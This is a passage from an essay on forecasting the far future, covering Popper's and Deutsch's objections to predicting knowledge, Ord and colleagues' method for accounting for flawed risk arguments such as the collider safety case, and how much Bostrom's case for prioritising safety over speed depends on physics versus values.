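Deutsch (1997) made a bolder forecast just before the discovery. In *The Fabric of Reality*, he argued that Tipler's collapsing universe should be the prevailing theory of the future until someone refuted it. He started from the strong form of what he called the Turing principle, which implies that physics sets no upper limit on the number of steps a computer can perform. As far as he knew, only a universe that collapsed in Tipler's uneven way would allow infinitely many steps, so he inferred that ours must collapse that way. Since life would have to steer such a collapse, he also inferred that intelligent beings would survive to the end.

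He later abandoned the theory because observations had ruled it out. To his credit, he had said from the start that they could. But the episode shows the risk of deducing the fate of the universe from a principle about computers, however well that principle works on Earth.

### Can anyone forecast knowledge?

Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* that nobody can predict the course of human history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it. Nobody can predict scientifically what people will learn, because anyone who could describe a future discovery in detail would already have made it.

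In *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch told Walker that a forecaster in 1900 could not have allowed for nuclear power, because radioactivity was a recent discovery and nobody knew it could produce useful energy. Someone who had somehow learned about nuclear power might have predicted that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming. That forecast would also have failed, because it left out the environmental movement that later opposed nuclear power. Deutsch thinks that even the orbit of Mars is predictable only if nobody decides to move Mars.

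This is a stronger objection to forecasts of what people will do than to limits on what they can do. If relativity is right, no signal will ever outrun light, whatever anyone discovers. But a supposed limit can also be wrong if it reflects only the methods known at the time. Burning a kilogram of coal releases about 3 × 10⁷ joules. Splitting the atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235 releases more than two million times as much, so a limit based on the best fuels of 1900 would have been far too low. E = mc², which dates from 1905, implies a limit of 9 × 10¹⁶ joules per kilogram, and no later discovery has exceeded it.

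Deutsch also warns that a forecaster who knows what technology will allow can still be wrong about what people will want. He imagines an ancient master builder who somehow foresees exactly what builders can do today and confidently predicts mile-high cathedrals by the year 2000. Tipler replied that such a building would still cost too much, and that someone will build the cathedral eventually. But a prediction without a date is less informative, because it can never be proved wrong.

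Popper's argument would be weaker if knowledge stopped changing what people did. Deutsch told Walker that static societies are easier to predict while they survive. A singleton that preserved its goals for a trillion years would be an extremely static society. Once it existed, its future might be easier to forecast than the next century of human politics, although nobody could say beforehand which goals it would have.

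Knowledge might also stop growing because nothing useful is left to learn. Tegmark's argument that the distant future is easier to analyze than the near one depends on technology reaching a ceiling. Deutsch hopes and expects that understanding will grow without end, which Horgan calls delusional in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* If Horgan is right, new discoveries will eventually stop overturning old forecasts. But science could stall before anyone finds out what dark energy is, and the existing forecasts would then stop changing even if they were wrong.

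### When the argument is less reliable than its answer

Suppose that a careful calculation gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the calculation is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

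If the argument has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, this becomes

P(X) = 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01r

where r is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The formula doesn't say what r is, but the result depends heavily on it:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed (r) | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 2 in a billion |
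| 1 in a million | 11 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |

If r is more than about 1 in 10 million, most of the danger comes from the possible flaw, and refining the original calculation will hardly help.

A 1 percent chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if they checked them all as closely as the top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine an argument of about 30 steps that a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory was safe. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of one. The argument's risk estimate was less than 2 in a billion per year, so the chance of an error matters far more than the estimate.

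Physicists have given much smaller figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper argues that the chance of such a number being wrong is far larger than the number itself. With a 1 percent chance of a flaw, the figure would fairly summarize the risk only if r, the chance of disaster given a flaw, were below about 10⁻³⁸.

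Arguments can fail in their theory, their model or their calculations. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin used Earth's heat to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was incomplete because nobody knew that radioactivity supplied extra heat. The true age is more than a hundred times greater. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. Dyson's mistake about the sky was also in the model, because he left out the cosmological constant that general relativity allowed. Some errors do little harm, such as the apparent double-counting in Krauss and Starkman's limit on computation.

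A second argument can reduce the danger. If two arguments each have a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01 percent. But if half of each argument's risk comes from a theory they share, that chance is still about 0.5 percent. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used several arguments. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. Even if they could lose their charge, dangerous ones would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

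The formula also applies to claims that something is impossible. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure of the argument that physics rules out endless thought, and would give endless thought a 1 in 10 chance if that argument failed. The overall chance is then 1 in 1,000. If endless thought had infinite value, that small chance would outweigh every finite concern, which is a good reason to be suspicious of infinite values in practical decisions.

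Deutsch would object to r itself. He accepts a probability when it comes from a good explanation, as with the chance that an asteroid from the asteroid belt will hit Earth. He rejects Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, because it depends on things nobody can know. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody knows r for the collider either, but their argument doesn't require a precise value. Anyone who can't rule out an r above 1 in 10 million isn't justified in using the one-in-a-billion figure as it stands.

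Ord and colleagues respond to the objection that their reasoning could forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply their formula to their own method. In one example, the method raises a risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. A reader who gives the method only a 10 percent chance of being right should still estimate the risk at about one in 10 million.

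### Which claims need which physics?

The main claims about the far future differ greatly in how much unsettled physics they use.

| Physics needed | Claims that depend on it | What could overturn them |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamics and the light-speed limit | Erasing information takes energy; a fast mind can't be as large as a galaxy; an attacker sees a distant target only as it used to be | A way around the second law, or faster-than-light travel |
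| The behavior of dark energy | Groups of galaxies lose contact for ever; each can have its own singleton; no civilization can erase more than about 10¹²⁰ bits | Proof that dark energy fades |
| Quantum gravity | Civilizations can compute with black holes, create baby universes, or have infinitely many thoughts in a collapsing universe | A tested theory, which nobody has |

Thermodynamics is older than quantum mechanics and relativity, and neither overturned it. The light-speed limit has stood since 1905. Physicists have known about dark energy only since 1998, and recent surveys already give some reason to doubt that it is constant. Claims about proton decay and the stability of empty space are less settled than those about dark energy but more settled than those about quantum gravity, because they depend on particles and forces at energies that no accelerator has reached.

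A claim is only as secure as the least secure physics it uses. The Landauer limit is in the first row, but the claim that a kilogram of matter can supply the energy for 4 × 10⁶⁹ erasures also uses the de Sitter temperature, which depends on dark energy. The claim also requires a way to turn matter completely into energy. If tiny black holes are the only way, the claim belongs in the last row.

### Premises that no physics experiment can supply

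Moravec and Bostrom could agree on every law of physics and still disagree about whether competing minds will form a lasting ecology or a singleton. That depends on how fast a leader's advantage grows, whether rivals can trust one another, and what they want. Ćirković notes that the laws of physics are well tested but nobody has a deep, predictive theory of life and intelligence.

Even the claim that each galaxy will stay with whoever settles it first is only partly about physics. We can use physics to calculate how far a laser beam spreads and how long it takes to arrive, but not whether the settlers will stay united, whether a message could persuade them to surrender, or how much an attacker would sacrifice to hurt them. Suppose the physical part of the argument has a 90 percent chance of being right and the premises about minds have a 50 percent chance. If the two are independent, the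 whole argument has a 45 percent chance of being right. Certainty about the physical part would raise that to only 50 percent.

History offers some evidence about minds, but Popper warned against treating a trend as a law that holds everywhere, because a trend can reverse when the conditions behind it change. This weakens Bostrom's appeal to the long growth of human societies from bands to nations. His argument about arms races holds up better because it gives a reason why a singleton might form, and people can examine that reason without knowing what the next century will bring.

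The same is true of Fearon's account of war. Game theory can show how large a first-strike advantage must be to make peace impossible, but someone still has to find out whether the rivals in question would have an advantage that large, and those rivals don't exist yet.

### Does any present decision depend on the answers?

In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimates that our local supercluster has about 10¹³ stars, and that each could support 10 billion people. If people live for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses tens of trillions of possible lives. Despite this loss, Bostrom argues that safety matters much more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and extinction would lose everything. He estimates that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

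That conclusion barely depends on unsettled physics. If dark energy is constant, a delay of about 50 million years would lose 1 percent of the galaxies within reach, by Ord's figures. If dark energy fades to nothing, no galaxy passes permanently out of reach. If a Big Crunch comes in 20 billion years, 1 percent of the remaining time is 200 million years. Even in the example with expanding neighbors 230 million light-years away, losing 1 percent of the territory takes about 3 million years. These delays are all far longer than any that people are now considering.

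Bostrom's conclusion that safety matters more than speed depends much more on values than on physics. His argument assumes that losing possible future people is bad in the same way as losing existing people. Someone who cares only about existing people would give speed more weight, because everyone alive today would die before a long delay ended.

It also assumes that going slower can make people safer. Deutsch doubts this, arguing that earlier civilizations fell because they knew too little about things like hygiene and farming, and that none has fallen because it had too much scientific knowledge. But until the 20th century, nobody knew how to destroy a civilization within hours, so history offers little evidence about that danger. Learning more about dark energy wouldn't settle the disagreement.

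A skeptic can therefore reply that forecasts about the far future have no practical consequences yet. Preventing nuclear war or an engineered pandemic is worthwhile for the sake of the eight billion people already alive. The possibility of settling galaxies might justify spending more on prevention, but the work would be much the same. Nobody can yet launch a probe that could settle another star, and the people who eventually can will know more physics than we do.

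Popper's own advice on planning supports this reply up to a point. He thought governments should tackle one recognized problem at a time, watch for unintended results and correct their mistakes. Energy or medical policy can work that way, but a fleet of self-copying probes can't, because nobody could catch it after launch, and news of a mistake in another galaxy would take millions of years to come back. If early settlement lasts, whoever permits the first launch will have to rely on a forecast. Until then, the main thing to avoid is a commitment that would take that choice away, such as letting one country or company claim the right to launch without anyone else's consent.
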